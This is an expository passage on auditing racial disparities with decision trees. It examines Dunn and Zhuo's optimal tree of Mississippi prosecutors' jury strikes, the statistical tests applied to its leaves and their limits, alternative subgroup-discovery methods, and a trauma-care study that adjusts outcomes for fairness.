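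A search with many random starts will probably find the best tree or a good approximation, but it cannot prove that it has. Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues write of "optimal or near-optimal solutions". Sujichantararat's MIT thesis (2024) also notes that local search from random starts does not by itself guarantee a global optimum. Dunn and Zhuo very likely used this search for the Mississippi tree, since *Optimal Policy Trees* (2020), which they wrote with a colleague, describes the software training its trees this way. Dunn and Zhuo call their feature selection exact but do not make that claim about the tree.

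Other researchers have since found faster ways to get a proof. One approach, dynamic programming, works because the two sides of a split do not affect each other. Let E(S, d) be the lowest total that a group S can contribute with at most d further levels of questions. Then

E(S, d) = the smaller of (error if S becomes a leaf) and minⱼ [ α + E(S without feature j, d − 1) + E(S with feature j, d − 1) ]

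Many groups come up more than once. Jurors who know the defendant and have no past accusation form the same group whichever question comes first, so the program solves for that group once and stores the answer. Hu and colleagues also use lower bounds to reduce the search. If the loss from a partial tree's finished leaves, plus the penalty, is already at least as high as the total for the best complete tree found so far, the program can discard every tree that keeps those leaves.

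Methods of this kind now handle data sets with hundreds of thousands of rows, according to van der Linden and colleagues. Deeper trees are still difficult. *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees*, a November 2026 comparison of solvers, found that an hour was too short to prove a tree of depth four or five optimal on many data sets. The Mississippi record is small, so someone could probably check today whether Dunn and Zhuo's tree is the best of its size.

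### How optimal and greedy trees compare

Tests of optimal trees against CART have given conflicting results, and van der Linden and colleagues trace most of the conflict to depth limits. Researchers who reported an advantage for optimal trees had usually limited CART to the same depth, while those who reported the opposite had let CART grow deeper. In a study whose final version appeared in 2026, van der Linden and colleagues ran both methods on 109 real data sets and tuned the size of each tree by cross-validation.

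At equal depth, the optimal trees classified more test cases correctly than CART, by an average of 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. CART without a depth limit did marginally better than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times larger. The main advantage of optimal trees is therefore their smaller size. This matters more to an audit than a point or two of accuracy, because the auditor has to compare jurors of different races within each leaf, and five times as many leaves would leave few jurors in each.

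Van der Linden and colleagues could check the splits themselves on simulated data, because they knew the eight-leaf tree that had generated the outcomes. With enough rows, both methods predicted perfectly, but CART used 11 leaves. When they limited CART to depth four, one level more than the true tree needed, its accuracy levelled off at 98% however much data it had. The two methods recovered about the same share of the true splits, but CART added more false ones, and their number grew with the number of features. False splits matter more in an audit than in a prediction model, because the splits in an audit define the groups that people then argue about. The Mississippi record, with about 60 features, is the kind of data where CART could be expected to add false splits.

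These results depend on tuning. Without it, the optimal trees overfitted small data sets and did worse than CART trees of the same depth. A lack of tuning may also partly explain a less favourable result in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026). Its gradient method, which trains trees by gradually adjusting numerical weights, did best on 13 data sets with two outcomes, while CART did best on six. The gradient method also clearly outperformed an exact method. Van der Linden and colleagues list an earlier comparison with the same gradient method among those that ran optimal trees without tuning.

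Optimal trees are not always smaller, either. In *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025), an exact method beat CART at the same depth but usually produced larger trees, because it used nearly all the leaves it was allowed. A penalty on each split prevents this. A tree may also perform well without being proven optimal. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar and colleagues (2025) optimised only the upper part of the tree, chose the splits near the leaves greedily, and lost almost no performance. In the November 2026 comparison, no solver was clearly best on test data, although they differed a good deal on training data. Dunn and Zhuo's tree is therefore unlikely to predict much worse than the true optimum, but its lower splits could still differ, which would change who belongs to which leaf.

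### The five leaves of the Mississippi tree

Dunn and Zhuo trained their tree on the same 70% of strike-eligible jurors as their regression, but left out both features that depend on the juror's race. If the tree had split on race, each leaf below that split would have contained only Black jurors or only other jurors, with nobody to compare them to. The tree groups jurors by the facts other than race that best predict a strike, and Dunn and Zhuo then compare Black jurors with other jurors within each group.

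The tree asks four questions in a row, and a "yes" to any of them ends the path.

| Leaf | Strike rate | Significant racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accused of a crime | 93% | No |
| Never accused, but knows the defendant | 65% | Yes |
| Neither of these, but a family member was accused of a crime | 56% | Yes |
| None of these, but hesitates about the death penalty | 100% | No |
| None of the four | 17% | Yes |

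The tree adds a grouping of jurors but no new reasons for strikes, because all four of its features are also in the reporters' regression and in Dunn and Zhuo's own.

The rates also show roughly how large the leaves are. The prosecution struck about 24% of eligible jurors overall but at least 56% in each of the other four leaves, so the last leaf must hold more than four-fifths of the jurors. It must then account for around 60% of all strikes. Most of the jurors whom prosecutors struck therefore had never faced an accusation, did not know the defendant, had no accused relative and did not hesitate about the death penalty.

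The choice of error measure may have contributed to this large remainder. If a tree is trained to minimise misclassification, separating jurors with a 10% chance of a strike from jurors with a 40% chance does not reduce its error, because it predicts "not struck" for both. Van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees classify best when they minimise misclassification directly, but an auditor wants to know the strike rates. Dunn and Zhuo write that they trained the tree to predict the probability of a strike, but they do not name the error measure.

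### Fisher's exact test and Holm's correction

Within each leaf, Dunn and Zhuo used Fisher's exact test to compare the strike rates of Black and other jurors. The test holds fixed the number of jurors of each race in the leaf and the total number the prosecution struck. It then calculates the probability of a gap at least as unusual if the strikes had fallen on the jurors at random.

In an invented example, a leaf has 13 Black jurors, of whom the prosecution struck 11, and five others, of whom it struck one. There are 18,564 ways to choose 12 of the 18 jurors. In 390 of them, exactly 11 of the 12 are Black, and in 13 all 12 are. All the remaining outcomes are more probable than the one observed, so the p-value is (390 + 13)/18,564, or about 0.022. This calculation is exact for any number of jurors, whereas the usual approximations become unreliable in small groups. The p-value still depends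 heavily on the number of jurors. With ten times as many and the same strike rates, it would be far below one in a trillion.

The five leaves require five tests. If race made no difference in any leaf and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 could be as high as 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The Holm–Bonferroni correction keeps this chance at 5% or less. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/5, the second with 0.05/4, the third with 0.05/3 and so on. Once a p-value exceeds its threshold, the analyst treats that gap and all the remaining ones as not significant.

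Suppose the five p-values are 0.0004, 0.004, 0.022, 0.30 and 1. The limits for the first three are 0.01, 0.0125 and about 0.017. The first two gaps are significant but the third is not, although it would have been if the analyst had run only that test.

Three of the gaps in the Mississippi tree remained significant after the correction: those among jurors who knew the defendant, jurors with an accused relative, and jurors with none of the four features. Dunn and Zhuo give this number in their abstract and analysis. In their conclusion, they report a significant disparity in two groups, which is probably a mistake, since they list all three in the analysis.

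The other two leaves are weak evidence of equal treatment. In one, the prosecution struck everyone who hesitated about the death penalty, so no racial gap was possible. The other, for accused jurors, had so few white jurors that a test could easily have missed a real difference. Craft's count for the whole record showed a gap of 36 points among accused jurors.

### Jurors who knew the defendant

Dunn and Zhuo focus most on the jurors who had never been accused but knew the defendant. The prosecution struck 85% of the Black jurors in this leaf and 20% of the others, a gap of 65 percentage points and a rate ratio of 4.25. The odds of a strike were 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.67 for Black jurors and 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 for the others, so the odds ratio is about 23.

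The overall rate of 65% also reveals the racial makeup of the leaf. If b is the share of Black jurors, then

0.85b + 0.20(1 − b) = 0.65

and b is about 0.69. Only about a third of all eligible jurors were Black, but DeCamp and DeCamp had already found that Black jurors in these trials were much more likely to know the defendant. By the same arithmetic, about 90% of the jurors whom the prosecution struck in this leaf were Black, and about 70% of those it did not strike were not.

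Dunn and Zhuo's regression could not have shown a gap of this size. In a trial with a Black defendant, its odds ratio between Black and white jurors is about 4.8, whether or not they know the defendant. For jurors who know him and have no other listed feature, the model gives strike probabilities of about 74% and 38%, after a correction for the class weights that Dunn and Zhuo probably used. The actual rates in the leaf were further apart in both directions. The comparison is rough, because some jurors in the leaf had other features and not every defendant was Black, but it suggests that knowing the defendant counted for much more when the juror was Black. (Studies that used other methods on the same record disagree about where the gap is largest.)

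### The reply to Justice Thomas

Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *Flowers v. Mississippi*, argued in Dunn and Zhuo's summary that the State's strikes were appropriate because most of the people it removed knew Flowers or his family and would have been biased. Dunn and Zhuo accept that knowing a defendant can bias a juror, but object that the State did not apply this reason to everyone, since it struck only 20% of the jurors who knew the defendant and were not Black. They conclude that the leaf "clearly demonstrates a racial bias in the policy of the State".

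This is a strong reply to the general claim that prosecutors in the district struck jurors simply for knowing the defendant. If they had, the strike rate would have been high for both Black and non-Black jurors who knew the defendant. A prosecutor who kept four-fifths of the non-Black jurors in this group cannot easily claim to have followed a fixed rule. This argument compares groups of jurors in the same way that courts compare individual jurors under *Batson*.

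But Justice Thomas was writing about one defendant, Flowers, and the jurors the State struck at his trial. The leaf pools jurors from 89 trials across the district, with many different defendants. It shows how prosecutors there treated such jurors on average, but not whether the State struck jurors at Flowers's trial because they knew him.

The column "knows the defendant" also covers very different relationships. A cousin and someone who once sold the defendant a car both count as "yes". If Black jurors more often had close ties to the defendants, prosecutors could have struck more of them under a rule based on closeness and not race. Such a rule would have to be strict for close ties and very lenient for distant ones to produce rates of 85% and 20%.

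Pooling trials can also create a racial gap. Suppose prosecutors strike 90% of the jurors who know the defendant in some trials and 10% in the rest, regardless of race. If 60 Black jurors and 10 other jurors know the defendant in the first set of trials, and 10 Black jurors and 20 other jurors do in the second, the pooled strike rates are 79% for Black jurors and 37% for the others, although no trial has a racial gap. To produce rates of 85% and 20% this way, the two groups of jurors would have to appear in almost entirely separate trials. That seems unlikely for a whole district over 25 years, but only a comparison within trials could rule it out.

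Evidence from Flowers's own trials is a more direct answer to the dissent. The State struck Carolyn Wright partly because she knew several defence witnesses, yet it accepted white jurors who also had connections to many people in the case. The district-wide leaf makes it harder to believe this inconsistency was isolated.

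## How far subgroups found by a tree can be trusted

Dunn and Zhuo found no significant racial gap among jurors with a past accusation. Yet Craft reports that in the same record prosecutors struck 96% of accused Black jurors and only 60% of accused white jurors. The two results are compatible, because a test on a small group can easily miss a large gap. The significant gaps also need checking, because they depend on how the analysis treats separate trials, which jurors it tests, and which of many similar trees the software returned.

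### Why a large gap can fail a significance test

Neither source gives the number of accused jurors, but the strike rates suggest their racial makeup. The prosecution struck 93% of the jurors in this leaf. If b is the share who were Black and Craft's rates apply, then

0.96b + 0.60(1 − b) = 0.93

and b is about 0.92, or eleven Black jurors for every white one. (This is approximate, because Dunn and Zhuo may have used only part of the record.)

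Suppose the leaf held 55 Black jurors, of whom the prosecution struck 53, and five white jurors, of whom it struck three. It then accepted two jurors of each race. The p-value from Fisher's exact test is the probability that four jurors chosen at random from the 60 would include at least two of the five white ones, which is 15,405/487,635, or 0.032. That is below 0.05 but above the limit of 0.025 set by Holm's correction. The limit is 0.05/2 because three of the five leaves had significant gaps and so smaller p-values, which makes this leaf the fourth to be tested. A gap of 36 points would therefore count as "not significant". With twice as many jurors and the same strike rates, the p-value would be about 0.0015 and the gap would be significant.

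Strike rates near 100% make the problem worse, because all the information lies in the few jurors the prosecution accepted. If it had accepted only one of the 60, and that juror was white, the p-value would be 5/60, or 0.083. With only one juror accepted, no pattern of strikes could have been significant. A tree that predicts strikes tends to produce leaves like this, because it splits jurors into groups in which nearly everyone had the same outcome.

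The power of a test is the chance that it detects a gap of a given size. If the true strike rates were 96% and 60%, the test in the invented leaf would have about a 44% chance of detecting the gap at the 0.025 limit. Gastwirth (2016), in *Statistical Testing of Peremptory Challenge Data for Possible Discrimination*, calculated the power of Fisher's test for two trials that reached the U.S. Supreme Court. In *Miller-El v. Dretke*, the prosecution struck 14 of 42 potential jurors, and 11 of the 42 were Black. In *Foster v. Chatman*, it struck nine people from a panel with only four Black members.

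| True odds ratio | Power in *Miller-El* | Power in *Foster* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 10% |
| 3 | 31% | 19% |
| 4 | 46% | 28% |
| 5 | 59% | 36% |

Medical researchers usually design studies to have a power of 80%. In *Foster*, the power would be only 62% even with an odds ratio of 10. Gastwirth concludes that when the power is this low, a non-significant result does not show that a prosecutor was fair, and courts have to rely on other evidence.

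Tests on small groups miss many real gaps and exaggerate many of those they detect. His further argument, that a significant result in such a small group means the odds of a strike really were much higher for Black jurors, is therefore only partly right. In *Miller-El*, the result becomes significant when the prosecution strikes at least seven Black jurors. Striking seven of 11 Black jurors and seven of 31 others gives an odds ratio of (7/4)/(7/24) = 6, so every significant result shows an odds ratio of at least 6, even if the prosecutor's true odds ratio is 2.

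A confidence interval is more informative than a verdict of "not significant". For the invented leaf, the 95% interval for the racial gap runs from about 7 to 73 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with a very large gap, but they give only a very imprecise estimate of its size.

### Differences that remain within a leaf

The tree matches jurors in the same leaf on their answers to at most four questions. A path through Dunn and Zhuo's tree ends at the first "yes", so the leaf for jurors who know the defendant may include both jurors with an accused relative and jurors without one. If a larger share of the Black jurors in that leaf have an accused relative, that may explain part of the gap in strike rates.

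Dunn and Zhuo's regression gives a rough idea of how much of the gap accused relatives could explain. Its coefficient for an accused relative is 1.461. If 60% of the Black jurors in the leaf and 20% of the others had such a relative, the difference would add about 1.461 × 0.40 = 0.58 to the gap in log odds. The whole gap is log 23, or about 3.1, so accused relatives would explain less than a fifth of it.

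The leaf of jurors with none of the four features is much more mixed. It contains more than four-fifths of all eligible jurors, who differ in occupation, family and many other answers. However, Guo and colleagues still estimated an average gap of 37 points after adjusting for 120 features at once. Recorded differences within the leaves are therefore unlikely to explain most of the disparity, though unrecorded ones could.

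### Jurors from the same trial

Fisher's test assumes that jurors' outcomes are independent, but one prosecution team decides on all the jurors in a trial. Suppose a leaf contains 30 Black jurors from ten trials, three in each, and every team strikes either all three or none. The leaf then reflects ten independent decisions, not 30. The true standard error of the strike rate is √3, or about 1.7, times what the usual formula gives, and a p-value calculated as if the jurors were independent is too small. Guo and colleagues leave correlation in prosecutors' behaviour to future work, so the interval around their 37 points may also be too narrow.

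Within a single trial, Fisher's test accounts for the limit on peremptory strikes because it holds the total number of strikes fixed. Gastwirth objects to using the test on a table that merges several trials, as Dunn and Zhuo did for each leaf, because the calculation then assumes that the prosecution could have used any of its strikes on any juror in any trial.

He recommends the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares jurors only within their own trial. Suppose trial i contributes nᵢ jurors to a leaf, of whom bᵢ are Black, and the prosecution strikes mᵢ of them. If race makes no difference, the expected number of strikes against Black jurors is

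eᵢ = mᵢbᵢ/nᵢ

For each trial, the test subtracts eᵢ from the actual number of strikes against Black jurors. It then adds up these differences and checks whether the sum is larger than chance would produce.

In the invented example given earlier, prosecutors struck 90% of the jurors who knew the defendant in some trials and 10% in the rest, regardless of race. Pooling the trials gave strike rates of 79% for Black jurors and 37% for others, and Fisher's test on the pooled table has a p-value below 0.001. If each set of trials counts as a single trial, the expected number of strikes against Black jurors matches the actual number in both sets (54 in one and 1 in the other), so the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test finds no gap.

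The test can also detect a gap that is not statistically significant in any single trial. Gastwirth imagines three matching trials where the prosecution strikes two of three Black potential jurors each time. The result of one such trial is not significant even at the 10% level, but the three together have a p-value of about 0.005.

In the smaller leaves of the Mississippi tree, however, the test would lose much of the data. DeCamp and DeCamp analysed 2,542 potential jurors from the 89 trials, or about 29 per trial, some of whom the prosecution could not strike. The four smaller leaves together hold less than a fifth of the strike-eligible jurors, so an average trial has only one or two jurors in each. A trial contributes nothing to the test if all its jurors in the leaf are the same race, or if the prosecution struck all or none of them. The test could therefore examine the racial gap much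 more thoroughly among jurors with none of the four features than among those who know the defendant.

### Testing leaves on the data that shaped them

Dunn and Zhuo grew the tree on 70% of the eligible jurors. They do not state whether they ran the leaf tests on the same jurors, the other 30% or everyone.

Tree software picks splits that look good in its data, partly by luck. When it chooses among 60 features, even a split on a feature that had no influence on strikes would usually pass an ordinary significance test on the same jurors. The software repeats this search in every branch, so the problem with p-values after feature selection recurs at each split.

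This objection applies fully to differences between leaves, such as strike rates of 93% and 17%. It applies less to the racial comparison within a leaf, because the software grew the tree without using the jurors' race. Shuffling the racial labels within a leaf would therefore leave the tree unchanged. Fisher's test relies on this kind of shuffling, so if race had no relation to strikes or to the other features within the leaf, the test's p-values would be valid even on the training data.

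The protection disappears if the racial gaps influence the analysis. An analyst might try trees of several sizes and keep the one with the clearest gaps, or single out the widest gap. Dunn and Zhuo emphasise the 65-point gap among jurors who knew the defendant. If they chose this leaf because its gap was wide, 65 points is probably an overestimate. However, Justice Thomas's dissent gave them an independent reason to look at that group.

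#### Honest splitting

Honest splitting, a form of sample splitting, uses one part of the data to choose a tree's splits and the other to compute the estimates and tests for each leaf. Susan Athey and Guido Imbens proposed it in 2016 for trees that estimate how a treatment's effect varies between people. In their simulations, 90% confidence intervals from honest trees contained the true effect about 90% of the time. When the same data were used for both steps, the intervals did so only 74% to 84% of the time. But splitting the data left a smaller sample for each step, which raised the mean squared error of the estimated effects by 7% to 22%.

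Dunn and Zhuo had already set aside 30% of the jurors, so they could have tested the leaves on data that wasn't used to grow the tree. Accused jurors would have been the hardest group to test. If the training data had 60 of them, the test data would have about 26, perhaps two of them white. If the prosecution had accepted only one white juror and one Black juror from these 26, the p-value would be 0.15.

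Test data not used to build the tree would probably confirm the gap among jurors who knew the defendant. Suppose the test data included 40 of these jurors, and the prosecution struck 24 of the 28 Black jurors and two of the 12 others, which is close to the reported rates. The p-value would be about 0.00006. Even a small test sample can confirm a gap this wide, unless the jurors come from very few trials.

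#### Selective inference for trees

Anna Neufeld, Lucy Gao and Daniela Witten (2022) adapted selective inference to trees grown with CART. Their method uses all the data both to grow the tree and to test its branches, and corrects for this reuse. They show that it keeps the rate of false positives at the stated level, while an ordinary test on the training data does not.

The method would not settle the question about the Mississippi tree. It compares the average outcomes of two leaves, whereas the audit compares people of different races within one leaf. It also depends on a precise description of how CART chooses its splits. Dunn and Zhuo very likely used a search from many random starting trees, and such a description would be much harder to derive for that search.

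### Methods that search for the gap itself

A tree that predicts strikes can miss the group with the widest racial gap. In the following invented record, the gap exists only among younger jurors.

| Age | Race | Jurors | Struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | Black | 100 | 50 |
| Under 30 | White | 100 | 10 |
| 30 or over | Black | 100 | 30 |
| 30 or over | White | 100 | 30 |

The prosecution strikes 60 of the 200 jurors in each age group. If the tree leaves out race, age doesn't help it predict strikes, so it has no basis for splitting on age. An auditor who compares the races among all 400 jurors finds strike rates of 40% and 20%. This 20-point gap is the average of a 40-point gap among younger jurors and no gap among older ones.

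#### Causal trees

The trees that Athey and Imbens designed choose splits that separate people with large effects from people with small ones. In simplified form, they maximise the average squared gap. In the example, splitting on age raises this average from 0.20² = 0.04 to (0.40² + 0²)/2 = 0.08, so the tree makes that split. The honest version also subtracts a penalty for leaves whose gaps are imprecise.

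A causal tree searches for large gaps and will find some by chance, so honest splitting is essential. Athey and Imbens developed the method for treatments such as a drug or a policy. An auditor can substitute race for the treatment, but each leaf then gives only a conditional disparity. Guo and colleagues modelled the variation in the racial gap in the Mississippi record without a tree. They found that the gap varied most with whether a juror's family or friends had been accused, and less with whether the juror knew the defendant.

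#### Differential subgroup discovery

Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, search for a single group in which two populations have very different outcomes. A short rule, such as an age range combined with a diagnosis, defines the group. Their software, DiffSub, looks for the rule with the highest value of

(size)^γ × (difference in outcomes) − λ × (remaining dependence)

Size is the geometric mean of the fractions of each population that fall in the group, so a group with hardly any white jurors scores badly. The remaining dependence measures how strongly the outcome still varies with the other recorded features inside the group. The penalty on this dependence is meant to exclude gaps that come from those features, which an ordinary tree leaf does not exclude. The analyst sets γ and λ.

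Xu and Vreeken first tested DiffSub on simulated data in which they had hidden a group with an unusually large effect. DiffSub recovered the group more accurately than existing methods, including an honest causal tree. The honest tree did particularly poorly when belonging to a population influenced the other features, which is the setting closest to race.

Another test used a benchmark with simulated outcomes, so the true treatment effects were known. The error within the discovered groups was 1.73 for DiffSub and 2.33 for the honest tree. Without the penalty on remaining dependence, DiffSub's error rose to 3.77. A more complex model that people cannot easily read had the lowest error, 1.19.

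Xu and Vreeken also ran two tests on real data. In records of COVID-19 patients from two New York hospitals, DiffSub found a group in which many more men than women died: patients who were not Black and had diabetes but no hypertension or cerebrovascular disease. In census data, it compared the errors of two models that predicted income and found a group in which one model was wrong 20% of the time and the other 3%. The method can therefore examine either outcomes or model errors. It would also work on jury strikes, although they did not test it on a record of official decisions. They describe the groups it finds as hypotheses that need outside confirmation.

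#### FairTree and other audits of model errors

*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) starts from the errors of an existing prediction model. The algorithm tests whether the errors change with any recorded feature, splits on the feature with the strongest evidence, and repeats this in each new group until it finds no significant change. It distinguishes groups whose predictions are systematically too high or too low from groups whose predictions are only less reliable.

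In the simulations, detection again depended heavily on the size of the smaller group. Debelak simulated 500 cases, varying the size of the minority but keeping its error shift the same. The better of FairTree's two tests detected the shift 91% of the time when the minority had 100 cases, but only 32% when it had 50. When the features had no effect, this test gave a false alarm in at most 5% of the simulated data sets.

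Correlated features made the source of a problem harder to identify. In one simulation, an essay-scoring model penalised a particular topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. The same test always detected a problem, but identified the topic correctly in only 66% of cases. An auditor who found a racial gap in a leaf could make the same kind of mistake about a feature related to race.

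FairTree does not audit human decisions directly. An auditor could adapt it by training a model of jury strikes without race and then testing whether the model's errors vary with race. If the model predicted too few strikes against Black jurors in some group, this would reveal a conditional disparity in that group. Debelak demonstrated FairTree on a model that predicted income from census data, with some errors he had added deliberately.

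Searching for the largest differences can also produce groups that are hard to interpret. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) examined a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They clustered the images automatically and found 15 groups, with the model's accuracy ranging from 0.61 to 0.92. The least accurate group consisted mainly of images the model had classified as positive, so its defining trait was the model's own output. The researchers could not fully explain several of the other groups from the recorded facts about patients and images.

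### How many trees fit almost equally well

Even with a perfect method of testing the leaves, another tree might have divided the jurors differently and predicted their strikes just as well. Researchers call the collection of all models of a given type that fit almost equally well a Rashomon set. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, define it through the kind of score that optimal trees minimise, the share of people misclassified plus a penalty for each leaf. If C(T) is the score of tree T and T* is the best tree, the Rashomon set contains every tree up to the chosen depth with

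C(T) ≤ (1 + ε) × C(T*)

where the analyst chooses the tolerance ε. Suppose the best tree for the Mississippi record scores 0.20 and ε is 5%. The set then includes every tree that scores up to 0.21. With about 1,700 training jurors, a tree of the same size can misclassify 17 more of them and still belong to the set.

Such sets can be enormous. According to Arslan and colleagues, ten features and a depth of four may be enough for more than a trillion trees. An earlier program, TreeFARMS, lists every tree within the tolerance but in no particular order. SORTD, the program that Arslan and colleagues introduce, produces the best trees first, so a user can stop after the best thousand. It was up to a hundred times faster in their experiments. (The number of trees overstates the variety, because many of them differ only slightly.)

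Dunn and Zhuo's tree predicts a strike for every juror with at least one of the four features, because the strike rate is above one half in each of the four leaves that end in a "yes". The four questions can be asked in 24 different orders, and every order gives a tree with the same number of leaves that can make the same predictions. Misclassification therefore gives no reason to prefer the published tree. An error measure based on strike rates could distinguish between these trees, but Dunn and Zhuo do not name the measure they used.

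The order of the questions in a tree affects which leaf a juror belongs to. In the published tree, a juror who knows the defendant and has a past accusation belongs to the leaf of accused jurors. If the question about the defendant came first, the same juror would belong to the leaf of those who know him. The strike rates of 85% and 20% apply only to jurors who know the defendant and have never faced an accusation, and another order could give different rates.

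Only the group with none of the four features has the same members in all 24 trees. It is also by far the largest leaf and showed a significant gap, which makes that gap the most dependable of the three positive findings. It has received less attention than the gap among jurors who knew the defendant, but it concerns jurors whom prosecutors had none of the tree's four obvious reasons to strike.

Arslan and colleagues present the choice among near-equal trees as an advantage, because users can select one that meets a further requirement, such as fairness. In a legal dispute, each side could likewise select the tree that suits its case. An auditor should therefore report how the racial gap for a given group varies across the near-equal trees, and how often that group appears in them. For each leaf, readers also need to know the number of jurors of each race, the number struck, an interval for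 the gap, and which data were used to build the tree and which to test it.

A simpler check is to use the tree only to choose which questions to test. If the tree splits on whether jurors knew the defendant, the auditor can compare Black jurors with other jurors among everyone who knew the defendant, within each trial and preferably in data that the software did not use. The result would not depend on the order of the tree's splits.

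## A tree audit of hospital discharges after gunshot and stab wounds

The smaller leaves of the Mississippi tree held too few jurors for precise comparisons. In *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Prescriptive Tool to Address Racial Disparities*, Gebran, Thakur and colleagues (2023) applied optimal classification trees to a dataset more than twenty times as large as the Mississippi one. It covers 52,468 Black and white patients whom American trauma centres treated for penetrating injuries, mostly gunshot and stab wounds, between 2010 and 2016. The outcome is whether each patient went home from the hospital or to postacute care, such as a rehabilitation centre.

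| | Patients | Went to postacute care |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 31,470 | 3,800 (12.1%) |
| White | 20,998 | 4,504 (21.5%) |

White patients went to postacute care at 1.8 times the rate of Black patients, a raw gap of 9.4 percentage points and an odds ratio of 2.0. With this many patients, even a one-point gap would usually be statistically significant, so chance is very unlikely to explain the disparity.

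A hospital discharge is harder to attribute to one person than a jury strike, which the prosecutor alone decides. The discharge can depend on the doctor's advice, the patient's wishes, the insurer's approval and whether a rehabilitation centre has a free bed. A racial gap could arise at any of these points.

### Three trees and the rank of race

Gebran and colleagues grew their trees on 80% of the patients and tested them on the other 20%. The first tree left out race, as Dunn and Zhuo's tree of jury strikes did, and the second could split on race. The third used outcomes that the researchers had adjusted to remove the racial gap. They report that race was the second most important variable in the trees' predictions and treat this as evidence of unequal access to care.

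The usual measure of a feature's importance in a tree adds up how much all the splits on that feature reduce impurity or error. It shows how much the tree relies on the feature, but not which group fares worse. Race would get the same score if Black patients had the higher rate.

A feature's rank also does not measure its predictive strength, so race can rank second and still be a fairly weak predictor. Based on the totals above, splitting all patients by race lowers the Gini impurity by only 1.6%. Race alone has an AUC of 0.58, compared with about 0.74 in the Mississippi record. The unadjusted tree had a C statistic (the medical name for AUC) of 0.79.

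Like selection in a regression, the score also depends on which other features the record contains. If the tree had no information on insurance, for example, race's score could include part of insurance's effect.

These trees may also have been much harder to read than the five-leaf Mississippi tree. Thakur's poster about the project, *Alleviating Bias In Trauma Patient Disposition Using Intepretable Machine Learning*, gives a depth of ten. A full tree of that depth has 1,024 leaves, with an average of about 41 training patients per leaf. A doctor could follow one patient's path through such a tree, but hardly anyone could understand the whole tree.

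### How the adjustment changes outcomes

The adjustment comes from *The Price of Diversity* (Bandi and Bertsimas, 2021). It changes, or "flips", some of the recorded outcomes until the two groups have nearly the same rate. Bandi and Bertsimas also worked on the trauma study. *Interpretable algorithmic fairness in structured and unstructured data* (Bandi, Bertsimas and colleagues, 2024) extends the method and cites the trauma study as an application.

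Let n₁ be the number of white patients and p₁ the number of them who went to postacute care, and let n₂ and p₂ be the same numbers for Black patients. The program changes a share τ₁ of the white patients from postacute care to home and a share τ₂ of the Black patients from home to postacute care. The shares have to satisfy

(p₁/n₁ − τ₁) − (p₂/n₂ + τ₂) = ε

τ₁n₁ = τ₂n₂

The first equation sets the gap that remains, ε. The second keeps the total number of patients in postacute care fixed. Together they give the number of changes in each group:

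τ₁n₁ = τ₂n₂ = (n₂p₁ − n₁p₂ − n₁n₂ε) / (n₁ + n₂)

For the trauma record with ε = 0, this is

(31,470 × 4,504 − 20,998 × 3,800) / 52,468 ≈ 1,181

After the changes, 3,323 of the 20,998 white patients and 4,981 of the 31,470 Black patients have postacute care as their outcome, which is 15.8% of each group. The 2,362 changes affect 4.5% of all patients. Gebran and colleagues report exactly these two figures, 4.5% and 15.8%. (Bandi and colleagues give the common rate as 15.9%.)

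Both figures can be calculated from the four group totals without growing a tree. The calculation uses no information about patients' wounds, age or treatment, so the 4.5% is not an estimate of how many patients went to the wrong place. Gebran and colleagues also report that the disparity disappeared after the adjustment (p = 0.87), but the method sets the gap to nearly zero by design.

The 4.5% figure also makes the intervention look smaller than it is. Few patients went to postacute care, so the 1,181 changes among white patients affect 26% of those who went.

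#### Which patients the program picks

The program does use facts about patients to decide whose outcomes to change. Let yᵢ be 1 if patient i went to postacute care and −1 if the patient went home, and let zᵢ be 1 if the program flips this outcome and 0 if not. Bandi and colleagues choose the flips and the model's weights θ together, by minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ), xᵢ, θ )

where xᵢ holds the patient's features and ℓ is a loss such as the logistic loss. If zᵢ is 1, the expression yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ) equals −yᵢ, the opposite outcome. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights and the flips, and then rounds the flips so that each group has exactly the required number.

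To keep the loss low, the program tends to flip the outcomes that fit the model worst. These are white patients who went to postacute care despite a low predicted chance of it, and Black patients who went home despite a high predicted chance of postacute care. Gebran and colleagues used age, injury and gender at this stage. Flipping these patients' outcomes is medically reasonable up to a point, because sending home a badly wounded patient is more likely to be a mistake than sending home someone with a minor wound. But the program must flip 1,181 outcomes in each group however many mistakes doctors made.

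Bandi and colleagues also fit a tree to describe the flips. In data on American bar examinations, the tree shows that the program changed some non-white students with high test scores and grades from fail to pass, and some white students with low scores and grades from pass to fail. Thakur's poster has similar trees for patients, some of which include race "to visualize disparity". Race will matter in such a tree if the program flips Black patients in one direction and white patients in the other. The tree describes the program's changes, which are poor evidence of how doctors treated the patients.

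### Why the C statistic rose

The C statistic rose from 0.79 to 0.87 after the adjustment. This does not by itself show that the model improved, because changing the outcomes can raise the C statistic without improving any prediction. The following invented record has 200 patients and a model that ranks everyone with a severe injury above everyone with a mild one.

| Race | Injury | Patients | Postacute care, recorded | Postacute care, adjusted |
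|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Severe | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| White | Mild | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Black | Severe | 50 | 15 | 25 |
| Black | Mild | 50 | 5 | 5 |

The adjustment changes ten outcomes in each group and brings both rates to 30%. In the recorded outcomes, 45 of the 60 patients in postacute care and 55 of the 140 who went home had severe injuries, and the model's AUC is 0.68. After the adjustment, the counts are 55 of 60 and 45 of 140, and the AUC is 0.80. The model ranks the patients exactly as before, but its AUC rises because the program changed outcomes that the model had predicted incorrectly.

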